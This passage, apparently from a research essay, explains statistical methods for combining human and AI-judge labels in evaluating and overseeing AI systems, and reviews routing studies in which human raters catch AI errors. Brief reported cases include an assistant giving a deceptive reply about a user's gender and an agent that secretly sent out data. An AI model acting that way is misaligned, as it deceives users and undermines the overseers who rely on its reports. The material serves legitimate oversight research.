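Suppose people pass 116 of 200 trusted answers (58%) and the judge passes 121 of them (60.5%). The judge's pass rate is 2.5 points too high, so the formula lowers its 62% pass rate on the large set to 59.5%. The formula also works for scores. In the forecaster's terms, it adds the average innovation to the background and treats the human labels as unbiased anchors.

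A later version, called PPI++, lets the developer rely less on a poor judge:

λ × (average judge label on the large set) + average of (human label − λ × judge label) on the trusted sample

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. In the earlier case, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and a true accuracy of 60%, the best λ is about 0.7. The margins below assume 200 trusted labels and 10,000 verdicts.

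| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 62% | 1.0 |
| Human labels alone | 60% | 6.8 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 60% | 6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 60% | 5.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.7 | 60% | 4.9 |

The uncorrected judge has the narrowest margin and is the only one whose interval would usually miss the true value.

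Prediction-powered inference does better than the sensitivity and specificity correction because it also uses the share of trusted answers that were correct, while the correction uses the trusted sample only to estimate the judge's error rates. A developer could instead treat the human labels alone and the corrected pass rate as separate estimates and combine them by inverse-variance weighting. Algebraically, this gives the same precision as the best λ, a margin of 4.9 points.

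The sensitivity and specificity correction does not use the share of correct answers in the trusted sample, which is an advantage when that sample comes from a different population. Suppose the developer collected the sample from an older system that was right 80% of the time. The judge would have passed 76% of those answers, four points too few. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 adds those four points to the new system's 62% and gives 66%. The true figure is 60%, so the adjustment increases the error from two points to six. The sensitivity and specificity correction still gives 60%, which is the main reason Lee and colleagues prefer it.

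That advantage lasts only as long as the judge's error rates carry over to the new system, and they may not if that system makes subtler mistakes. Error rates can also depend on how an answer came about. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) evaluated systems that look up documents before answering. They let the judge's error rates vary with whether the system had found the right documents, whether it declined to answer and whether its answer was correct. Their preliminary analyses did not support simpler assumptions.

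### How many trusted labels a judge can save

In the example, prediction-powered inference roughly halves the number of trusted labels needed for a given precision. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that no correction method can reduce this number by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. They found smaller savings in practice.

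A short argument shows why this holds for yes-or-no verdicts. With unlimited free verdicts and the best λ, the share of labels saved is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. That squared correlation equals the product of two differences:

- the judge's pass rate on correct answers minus its pass rate on wrong answers
- the share of correct answers among those it passes minus the share among those it rejects

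The first difference can't exceed 1. The second is limited by the judge's accuracy. A judge that passes every answer is right exactly as often as the system is, and rejecting answers makes the judge more accurate than that only if most of the rejected answers are wrong. So if the judge is no more accurate than the system, at least half of the answers it rejects must be correct. The second difference is then at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the product can't exceed 0.5.

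Most judges of that quality save much less. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right. A judge that catches five of the ten wrong answers and rejects five correct ones is 90% accurate and saves 20% of the labels. A judge that catches all ten wrong answers but rejects ten correct ones is equally accurate and saves 44%.

The argument assumes that the trusted sample is random and that the judge passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. The second assumption is needed because the limit would not hold for a judge that always gave the opposite of the truth, since the developer could reverse its verdicts. The limit also doesn't apply to a judge that is more accurate than the system, and a nearly perfect judge could remove the need for nearly all the labels. That is little help to a company testing its newest model, which may well be better than any available judge.

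Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested whether using AI judges reduces the number of labels needed. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judged one another's answers to about 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. For each of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model, the researchers compared the number of labels needed to check the answers directly with the number needed to calibrate the judge. They assumed that the judge's verdicts were free and that the mix of correct and wrong answers was ideal.

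Calibrating the judge took fewer labels than direct checking for only 6 of the 56 pairs, and in the best case direct checking needed 1.45 times as many. On a second benchmark, with questions about images, calibration saved no labels for any pair. High judge accuracy did not reliably mean that calibration would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been right nearly as often.

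These results understate how useful the judges can be, because the comparison uses only the sensitivity and specificity correction. Our example judge would score only 1.02 on the same measure, even though it can halve the number of labels needed when the developer also uses the trusted sample's own pass rate. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 5 might have saved up to a fifth of the labels for GPT-5.5.

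Verdicts also cost money. Choi and colleagues calculated the price per human label above which each of the six successful pairs is cheaper than direct checking. These prices ranged from $0.09 to $21.55, and four were below a dollar. Lambert puts the price of a human label at a dollar or more, so those four would usually save money.

A developer can also need fewer labels, without using any judge, by drawing on the system's own confidence. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers into groups by stated confidence and checked a random sample from each group, in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for an ordinary random sample, so the method needed roughly a fifth fewer labels for the same error. The stated confidence only had to separate answers more likely to be right from those less likely to be, even if it was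 inaccurate as a probability. Taking equal numbers from each group instead raised the error to 4.56 points, because most of the answers were in one or two groups.

### Using limits on the judge's error rates

When trusted labels are scarce, the estimated error rates can be far off. For example, a judge that happens to catch all five wrong answers in a sample looks perfect. Chen and colleagues assumed only a minimum accuracy instead of exact rates, which gave a range for the true share.

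In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) get a single estimate by finding the failure rate and judge error rates that make all the human and AI labels most probable, while keeping the error rates within set intervals. For example, if the trusted sample contains ten failures and the judge flags nine, the method restricts the rate at which the judge catches failures to between about 71% and 94%. The interval narrows with more labels.

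The researchers calculate these limits from the same trusted sample, not from independent knowledge of the judge, as the paper's title suggests. The limits are 75% credible intervals, so the true rate will fall outside them fairly often. The researchers accept some bias in exchange for less random error. Mean squared error was up to roughly 9% lower than that of comparable methods, a modest gain. A version that sets separate limits for different levels of the judge's confidence did better, with an error up to roughly 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

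Sometimes a developer needs to know only whether the failure rate is below a safety threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 20% of acceptable answers. A system exactly at the threshold would have 27% of its answers flagged. With 10,000 verdicts and 200 trusted labels, 20 of them failures, the system passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 22.4% of its answers.

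That standard is demanding because it corresponds to a true failure rate of about 3.4%. A test that used only the 200 human labels would certify a system with an observed rate of up to about 6.5%. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the limit would be about 9%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from estimating those rates the "oracle gap". Their test beats direct checking only when the judge is good enough. They acknowledge that prediction-powered methods can detect safe systems more often, but their own test shows the developer which of the judge's error rates is causing the difficulty.

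### When the trusted labels are wrong

All of these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Choi and colleagues work out what happens when they aren't. Suppose the people who label the trusted sample accept 95% of correct answers but also 30% of wrong ones, perhaps because the wrong answers are persuasive. If 60% of the answers are correct, people will accept

0.95 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.69

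The human errors also distort the judge's measured error rates. If the judge and the humans make mistakes independently, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 appears to have a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.73. Correcting its 62% pass rate with those figures gives 69%, and prediction-powered inference gives the same result. Both estimates are much further from the truth than the uncorrected 62% because they measure how many answers people would accept instead of how many are correct.

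If the developer knows the human error rates, the same algebra corrects the human labels:

θ = (human acceptance rate − human false-acceptance rate) / (human sensitivity − human false-acceptance rate) = (0.69 − 0.3) / (0.95 − 0.3) = 0.6

Recovering the judge's own error rates takes another step. Let A be the share of all answers that are correct and pass the judge, and B the share that are wrong and pass. Then

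share that both accept = 0.95A + 0.3B

share that only the judge accepts = 0.05A + 0.7B

The developer can count both shares, which here are 0.537 and 0.083. Solving the equations gives A = 0.54 and B = 0.08. Dividing A by the 60% of answers that are correct and B by the 40% that are wrong gives the judge's true pass rates, which are 90% for correct answers and 20% for wrong ones.

This step requires conditional independence between the human and the judge. Suppose some wrong answers fool both. The judge still passes 80 of every 400 wrong answers, but people accept 48 of those 80 instead of the 24 expected under independence. The equations now give the judge a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.89, so it looks much better than it is. If the developer uses those rates to evaluate another system that is right 30% of the time, the corrected estimate is about 35%.

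Choi and colleagues derived these corrections but didn't test them on real human labels. The corrections also need a better reference to estimate the human error rates, such as a joint expert review of a sample of the labels, or several independent labels for each answer. Uncertainty about those rates limits the precision of the final estimate, however many ordinary labels the developer buys.

Forecasters have the same difficulty. Sunlight heats radiosondes at high altitude and biases their daytime readings, so forecasters correct the readings before using them as anchors. Fowler and colleagues note that the more weight a system gives its anchors, the more harm any remaining bias does.

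### Human judgment as the standard for values

It is less clear what it would mean for a human reference to be wrong on questions of value. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team that collected the golden labels, argued that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI on such questions. They reasoned that human values keep changing and that AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

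A commenter called Charlie on the Alignment Forum objected that this assumption fails on hard questions. People give different answers in different contexts, and sometimes reject their own answers when asked to reflect on them. They may even prefer the result of a non-human process. These contradictions would be impossible if every human answer were accurate. Charlie also expected AI to become good enough to predict how people would respond to new situations.

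In reply, Bridgers and colleagues conceded that "accuracy" might have been a misleading word, since people can misreport their values when they are rushed, lack expertise or have poor incentives. But they argued that people are "definitionally the source of information about human values", because something is a human value only if humans hold it. They suggested better ways to obtain that information. For example, selected people could deliberate on a series of questions, and an AI could draft principles from their answers, which the people could then criticise. The AI could also point out inconsistencies in their criticism.

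Charlie agreed that humans are the source but doubted that anyone could make them accurate in this way. People's conclusions can depend on what they happened to read or how someone framed an argument, and their snap judgments may be part of what they value. Charlie preferred that AI learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. If the AI could then predict a committee's verdict, the committee would not need to meet.

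Bridgers and colleagues answered that some human input would still be necessary to check whether the predictions were accurate. If they were, people could provide less input, but they would have to keep checking because values change and a capable AI might behave differently once it was in use.

This reply makes a convincing case for the need for a trusted sample. An AI that predicts a committee's verdicts is a judge with unknown error rates, and the way to measure them is to hold real meetings on a random sample of proposals. The reply also clarifies the role of ordinary labels. If the standard is what people would conclude after careful deliberation, a rater's quick label is a noisy measurement of that conclusion, and a developer can estimate how often the two differ.

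Charlie's point about framing is harder to answer. Suppose two careful panels hear the same arguments in different orders, and one approves 70% of a system's answers while the other approves 55%. If the developer used either panel as the trusted reference, every corrected label would reflect the order in which that panel heard the arguments. Unless the developer has a reason to prefer one order, they can honestly report only the range from 55% to 70%.

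## Experiments that combine human and AI ratings

Inverse-variance weighting blends two judgments into one, but the main experiments on AI oversight have tested routing, which uses either the human's answer or the AI's for each item. In the running example, a router would return 6 or 8, while weighting returns 7.6. With yes-or-no labels, the two approaches can choose the same answer. When the human and the AI disagree, a log-odds vote gives the answer of the one more likely to be right. A router that picks the more confident source does the same if the stated confidences are accurate and both answers were equally likely beforehand.

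Three successive studies have tested routing on tasks that resemble real oversight. Rishub Jain is an author of all three, so they are not independent replications.

### Routing by the AI's confidence

For the Google DeepMind study of factual accuracy, Jain and colleagues built an AI rater by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro on examples of human fact-checking. For each sentence, the model listed the factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of its repeated samples that gave the more common verdict, which could range from 0.5 to 1 because there were only two possible verdicts.

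The routing rule used the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority verdict otherwise. The first row of the table can be calculated from the other two by subtraction.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI accuracy | Human majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

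People were less accurate than the AI overall but 10.8 points more accurate on the 280 sentences (15% of 1,918) where the AI was least confident. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct labels. With this rule, people also have to rate only those 280 sentences.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably inflates the measured accuracy a little. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on one exact threshold.

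### Showing people evidence without a verdict

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The last figure in the bottom row is calculated from the other figures.

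| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. Researchers call this over-reliance. It is especially harmful on these sentences because the AI was wrong on about 40% of them, the router having selected them for the AI's low confidence. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving no significant improvement. Neither warnings that the AI could be wrong nor a bonus for accuracy prevented over-reliance.

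Showing raters only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Two other approaches avoided over-reliance on the AI but didn't help. Raters who saw only search results did about as well as unaided raters, and those who saw the AI argue for both verdicts did slightly worse, at 64.9%.

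To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only test with a larger group. The majority was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. The 91.3% figure warrants some caution because the larger group was open to people from earlier rounds, who had more practice than the unaided raters whose ratings produced the 89.3% figure.

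A later round compared practised raters with and without help.

| Help for practised raters | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Between the first and last rounds, the accuracy of unaided individuals on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably because of practice, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. Raters who have learned to find good evidence benefit less from the AI's searches, and copying its verdict can hurt their accuracy more. On the low-confidence sentences in the last round, unaided individuals were right 74.1% of the time and the AI 60.5%, and seeing the AI's full output lowered human accuracy to 70.0%. Most of the two-point gain from evidence may therefore have come from practice.

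### Opportunity, risk and the perfect chooser

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured the most a router could gain. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

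Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. The two were often right on different items.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong is the opportunity, here 12.7%. The share on which people are wrong and the AI is right is the risk, here 15.5%. A router that starts from the AI's answers gains from every part of the opportunity it captures and loses from every part of the risk it takes on:

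router's accuracy = AI's accuracy + captured opportunity − incurred risk

A perfect chooser would pick the right answer whenever either source had it. It would capture all of the opportunity with none of the risk, so its accuracy would be 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. Its advantage over the better single source always equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, so choosing between two sources that fail on the same items gains nothing.

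If the errors had been independent, people would have been right on 62.5% of the items Sonnet got wrong, and the opportunity would have been 21.7% of all items. It was much smaller because people and models tend to fail on the same items. On the test items, the correlation was 0.41 between human and model errors and 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini 3 Flash's errors. Always making the better choice between the human judgment and one model's would give 78–79% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for choosing between the two models. Although people were less accurate overall than Gemini, they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

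### What real routers achieved

Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations. Each combined a dataset, a measure of the AI's confidence, a method of rescaling that measure, and a pairing of one model with assisted or unassisted people. The researchers tried several routing rules on each configuration and kept the one that did best on the test items. Although this selection favored routing, the chosen rules were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better single source.

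The better single source is a hard standard to beat, because it differs between datasets and nobody could identify it without reference answers. Sonnet alone is an easier standard. Over all 3,163 test items, a router that chose between Sonnet and unassisted people by how consistent their answers were raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%. A perfect router would have reached 79.1%, so this one captured less than a tenth of the available gain. Nearly all of its net gain came from two datasets of factual questions, CulturalBench and FACTS.

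Routing did worst where human corrections would have been most valuable for safety. On the three datasets about deception and unsafe actions, this router missed about 59% of the available corrections. A router that chose based on the question's text missed the same ones. One reason is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. On unsafe household tasks, all five of Sonnet's samples agreed on the wrong answer in 39 cases where the human majority was right. The router chose the AI's answer in all 39, because human agreement couldn't exceed 100% and ties went to the AI.

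Shi and colleagues trained several predictors of correctness on a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-9B, including some that used its internal activity. None of the routers built from these predictors consistently beat the better single source.

### Help that removes useful corrections

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance. Some raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short rationale. Others worked through subtasks from Gemini, with answers already filled in where its confidence was high. The table shows the difference between each group and unassisted raters, in percentage points.

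| Change in human accuracy | Three answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All items | −0.8 | +2.0 |
| Items the model got right | +7.3 | +11.5 |
| Items the model got wrong | −16.1 | −14.4 |

A router gains only on items where people are right and the AI is wrong. When people saw Sonnet's suggestions, their accuracy on the items it got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of all items, so the share on which a router could gain shrank from 12.7% to 7.1%. That share also shrank when people worked through Gemini's subtasks, although they were more accurate overall. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss this loss. With both kinds of help, people had partly copied the AI's answers, as with pre-filled labels.

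For example, one user asked an assistant which statement about eating disorders matched the trend for the user's demographic group. The assistant's answer assumed that the user was male, but when the user then asked about their gender, the assistant said it had no information about it. The reference label for this reply is "deceptive", and all three unassisted raters chose it. Sonnet's suggestions included the view that the reply was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw them chose that answer, although the opposite answer was also on the screen.

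Offering alternatives was therefore a weak safeguard against Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset Liar's Bench and 16% of the time on a dataset of user preferences.

These comparisons are less reliable than those from a randomised experiment, because the researchers collected data for each condition in a separate study and could not establish that they had assigned people at random. The assistants also had no web search, which may help explain why Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy on FACTS by 26.3 points. Still, accuracy on items the model got wrong fell substantially with both kinds of help.

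### A wider gap between people and AI

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) earlier tested routing using 1,886 items covering factual questions, long documents, expert knowledge and deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 non-experts supplied the human answers. The researchers left out one dataset that the AI had almost mastered and tested the routers on 952 items.

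The AI was right on 68.9% of these items, people on 49.9% and the best router on 69.3%. The router's 0.4-point improvement over the AI amounts to four items. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with no benefit.

People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the items. The published accuracies imply that the AI was right and people were wrong on about 28%, so a router that switched to the human answer at random would introduce errors about three times as often as it corrected them. The AI's confidence was little help in finding the items where switching would correct an error. On the deception datasets, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

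On the items where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Seeing the answers had no clear effect on the number of useful corrections.

Splitting questions into subtasks worked well for some search and reading tasks but failed for deception. All 17 final answers on low-confidence deception items were wrong, whereas majorities of unaided raters had been right on nine. Xu and colleagues found that the AI's subtasks covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never addressed whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

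### Teams in which a person makes the final decision

Earlier research mostly tested a different arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human–AI systems. The paper expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation. A negative value means the human–AI team did worse than the comparison.

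| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |

AI advice usually made people more accurate, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. In one experiment, people were 81% accurate at identifying birds, the AI was 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. In another with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and together they reached 69%, below the AI's 73%.

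Routing can make human ratings useful even when the AI is better overall, as it was in the DeepMind study. The router in that study gave people only the sentences on which they were better than the AI.

The experiments may also have underestimated what people can learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same research and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after each decision. When participants saw the AI's explanations, teams tended to do better than the human or AI alone, whichever was better, if there was feedback (g = 0.30) and worse if there wasn't (g = −0.31). The estimate with feedback is too uncertain to rule out zero, and none of the experiments directly compared giving feedback with withholding it. Feedback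 also requires a known answer, so a developer could provide it only on practice items, and what people learned might not carry over to the real ones.

Berger and colleagues distinguish between people interacting with AI advice and statistical methods that combine independent judgments. They regard the benefits of statistical combination as well documented. For example, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic patient cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because the two made systematically different errors. Combining judgments in this way is closer to data assimilation than routing is, because every judgment contributes to the result. None of the three oversight studies reports a comparable test that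 combines individual human and AI answers by voting.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that an AI's confidence scores can be well calibrated without showing which answers are wrong. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. A router needs discrimination, which means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A judge that is right on 70 of 100 items and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use its scores to find the errors. If another judge reported 99% on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one, it would be poorly calibrated, but a threshold of 95% would find every error.

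Researchers often measure discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In Shi and colleagues' work, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68, while agreement among the three human raters scored 0.64 for predicting whether the human answer was right. Rescaling brought the stated probabilities closer to the actual accuracies but didn't necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

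How much discrimination a router needs depends on how good people are. Suppose people are right on a share a of the items the AI gets wrong, and wrong on a share b of those it gets right. Sending a group of items to people then helps only if the AI's error rate in that group is above

b / (a + b)

The table applies this formula to the unassisted raters in each study.

| Study | People right when the AI is wrong (a) | People wrong when the AI is right (b) | Error rate needed |
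|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, low-confidence sentences | 61.5% | 28.7% | 32% |
| Shi and colleagues, all items with Sonnet | 36.7% | 23.7% | 39% |
| Xu and colleagues, all test items | 29% | 41% | 59% |

In the DeepMind study, the AI was wrong on 39.5% of the sentences that went to people, well above the 32% needed. In the study by Xu and colleagues, it was wrong on 62% of its low-confidence items, barely above the 59% needed. Those items were also harder for people, whose majority accuracy was 35.2% on them compared with 49.9% overall, and this difference was enough to remove the advantage.

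With Sonnet, the required error rate of 39% is only slightly above its overall error rate of 35%, so modest discrimination might be enough if people did as well on the items Sonnet doubts as on the rest, as the formula assumes. Whether they did varied by task. Among the CulturalBench items on which Sonnet's samples disagreed, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 33, and Sonnet was right and people wrong on 17. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the corresponding counts were 11 and 17. A single threshold for both datasets would therefore send people some items on which they improve accuracy and others on which they reduce it.

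Similar overall accuracy also matters less than one might expect. Routing worked better in the DeepMind study, where the two sources were seven points apart in accuracy, than in the study by Shi and colleagues, where they were only three points apart. Combining sources with similar accuracy can produce a large gain if their errors differ, but only if the router can identify which items to send to each source.

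Differences between the tasks may matter most. Confidence-based routing helped with factual questions in all three studies. In Xu and colleagues' study, three of the four extra correct answers came from a dataset of web-search questions. An AI that finds conflicting sources may give different answers on different attempts, while a patient person can still look up the right one. But an AI that misses a deception may miss it every time. The studies also selected items differently. The DeepMind sentences came from ordinary conversations with Gemini, while Shi and colleagues excluded datasets on which a model was right more than 70% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

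### What the reference answers made possible

All three studies used reference answers both to build their routers and to score their methods. Jain and colleagues needed the answers to choose the threshold of 0.62, and the later teams needed them to rescale the confidence scores and set thresholds on training items. When overseeing questions that nobody can check, a developer would have to use a threshold set on easier questions.

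Evidence is limited on whether rules taken from other datasets or studies work. When Shi and colleagues left CulturalBench out of the training items, a threshold from other datasets still raised Sonnet's accuracy on it from 72.8% to 74.1%. But when they wrote routing instructions based on patterns that Xu and colleagues had found, the router was about one point less accurate than the AI alone. That difference could be due to chance, but the instructions clearly didn't produce the hoped-for gain.

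The reference answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Shi and colleagues describe a transcript on which assisted raters seemed to over-rely on the AI's claim that an agent had behaved suspiciously. But when the researchers read the transcript, they found that the agent had secretly sent out data, as the AI had said. For the items about users' preferences, the people who supplied the reference answers had the earlier conversation available, but raters did not see it, so some apparent mistakes may have been reasonable judgments.

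None of the studies tested whether a developer could set the weights or thresholds without reference answers, using the methods that forecasters apply to innovations or that Dawid and Skene apply to votes. Researchers could test this on the same datasets by hiding the reference answers, estimating each source's accuracy from the ratings alone, choosing the routing rule, and then scoring the rule against the answers. Even a successful test would cover only questions that someone had been able to answer, and people may contribute less on questions beyond their ability.

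When routing sends people only the items on which the AI is unsure, the developer never sees a human judgment on the AI's confident errors. The human labels are also not a random sample, so the developer can't simply use them to estimate the AI's overall bias. In the DeepMind study, the AI was wrong on about 8% of the sentences it kept, or roughly 125 of them. A random 200 of the 1,638 sentences would include, on average, about 15 of those errors. If people can recognise them, that is enough to warn the developer that such errors exist.

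## Training a reward model on mixed labels

After merging human and AI judgments, a developer trains a reward model on the combined labels. Suppose an AI judge that is right on 80% of similar pairs prefers answer A, and a human who is right on 63% prefers answer B. If their errors are independent and either answer was equally likely to be better, the odds on A are (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.37 / 0.63) = 2.35, or a probability of about 0.7. The developer can round this to "A is better" or use the probability itself as the label, and the choice affects what the reward model learns.

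### From a label to a loss

Lambert describes the usual way to train a reward model, which relies on the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap d between A's score and B's sets the probability that a person prefers A:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss. For a hard label, which says only that A won, the loss is −log P. For a soft label of 0.7, it is

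−0.7 log P − 0.3 log(1 − P)

| Score gap | Probability that A is preferred | Loss with a hard label | Loss with a soft label of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The hard-label loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so training on this pair always pushes them further apart. The soft-label loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, where the reward model's probability matches the label of 0.7.

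Hard labels cause this problem only when the developer rounds the votes to the majority verdict. Suppose 100 similar pairs each get one vote, 70 for A and 30 for B. The average hard-label loss is then the same as the soft-label loss, and the gap again settles at 0.85. Replacing all 100 labels with the majority verdict removes the 30 votes for B that would have stopped the gap from growing.

Another option is to keep the hard label and multiply its loss by a weight. A weight of 0.4 gives the pair the same initial pull as the soft label, but the pull doesn't reverse when the reward model's predicted probability passes 70%, as it would with the soft label. Weights are useful for making a less reliable rater's votes count for less than a reliable rater's on similar pairs.

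The developer can also leave the votes unmerged and build each rater's confusion matrix into the loss. Suppose people would prefer A in 70 of 100 similar pairs, and the judge matches their preference 80% of the time. The judge then picks A in 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 pairs, and a reward model trained on its votes settles at a gap of 0.49, which is too small. The corrected loss for a vote for A is

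−log(0.8P + 0.2(1 − P))

With this loss and the matching one for B, the gap settles at 0.85. The correction also limits the influence of a surprising vote. If the reward model already scores B 3 points above A, the gradient from a vote for A, taken with respect to the gap, has a magnitude of 0.95 under the ordinary loss but only 0.12 under the corrected one.

However, the error rates have to be right. A developer who thought the judge was only 70% accurate would get a gap of 1.39. The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all such pairs, which is false if, for example, the judge prefers longer answers.

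A soft label of 0.7 for answer A over answer B can mean that 70% of people prefer A, or that one answer is much better and the raters aren't sure which. The loss is the same in both cases and favors a small gap between the two answers' rewards, which is accurate only in the first case. In the second, the reward model has to learn from other pairs which kind of answer is better.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compares soft AI labels (probabilities) with hard ones in regressions that also use a limited number of human labels, for example on 300 of 2,974 comments, and reports that the soft labels improve the estimates. This favours keeping the probabilities, but the regressions estimate how labels relate to other variables, so the result may not carry over to reward models.

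No choice of loss removes a systematic error that the developer doesn't know about. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict preference scores from the scores of ten AI judges. The preference scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, not from human raters. The models explained about 58% of the variation in these scores, and still explained more than 50% when the researchers made 30% of the raters randomly erratic. Raters who were consistently too generous or too harsh, or who avoided the ends of the scale, did more harm. When half the raters erred in these ways, the models explained less than 40%. Because the raters were simulated, the experiment shows how the method responds to known errors, but not how real people err.

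### How choosing comparisons can expose a judge's bias

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the comparisons expected to improve the reward model most. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang et al., 2026) shows that active learning can turn a harmless bias into a harmful one.

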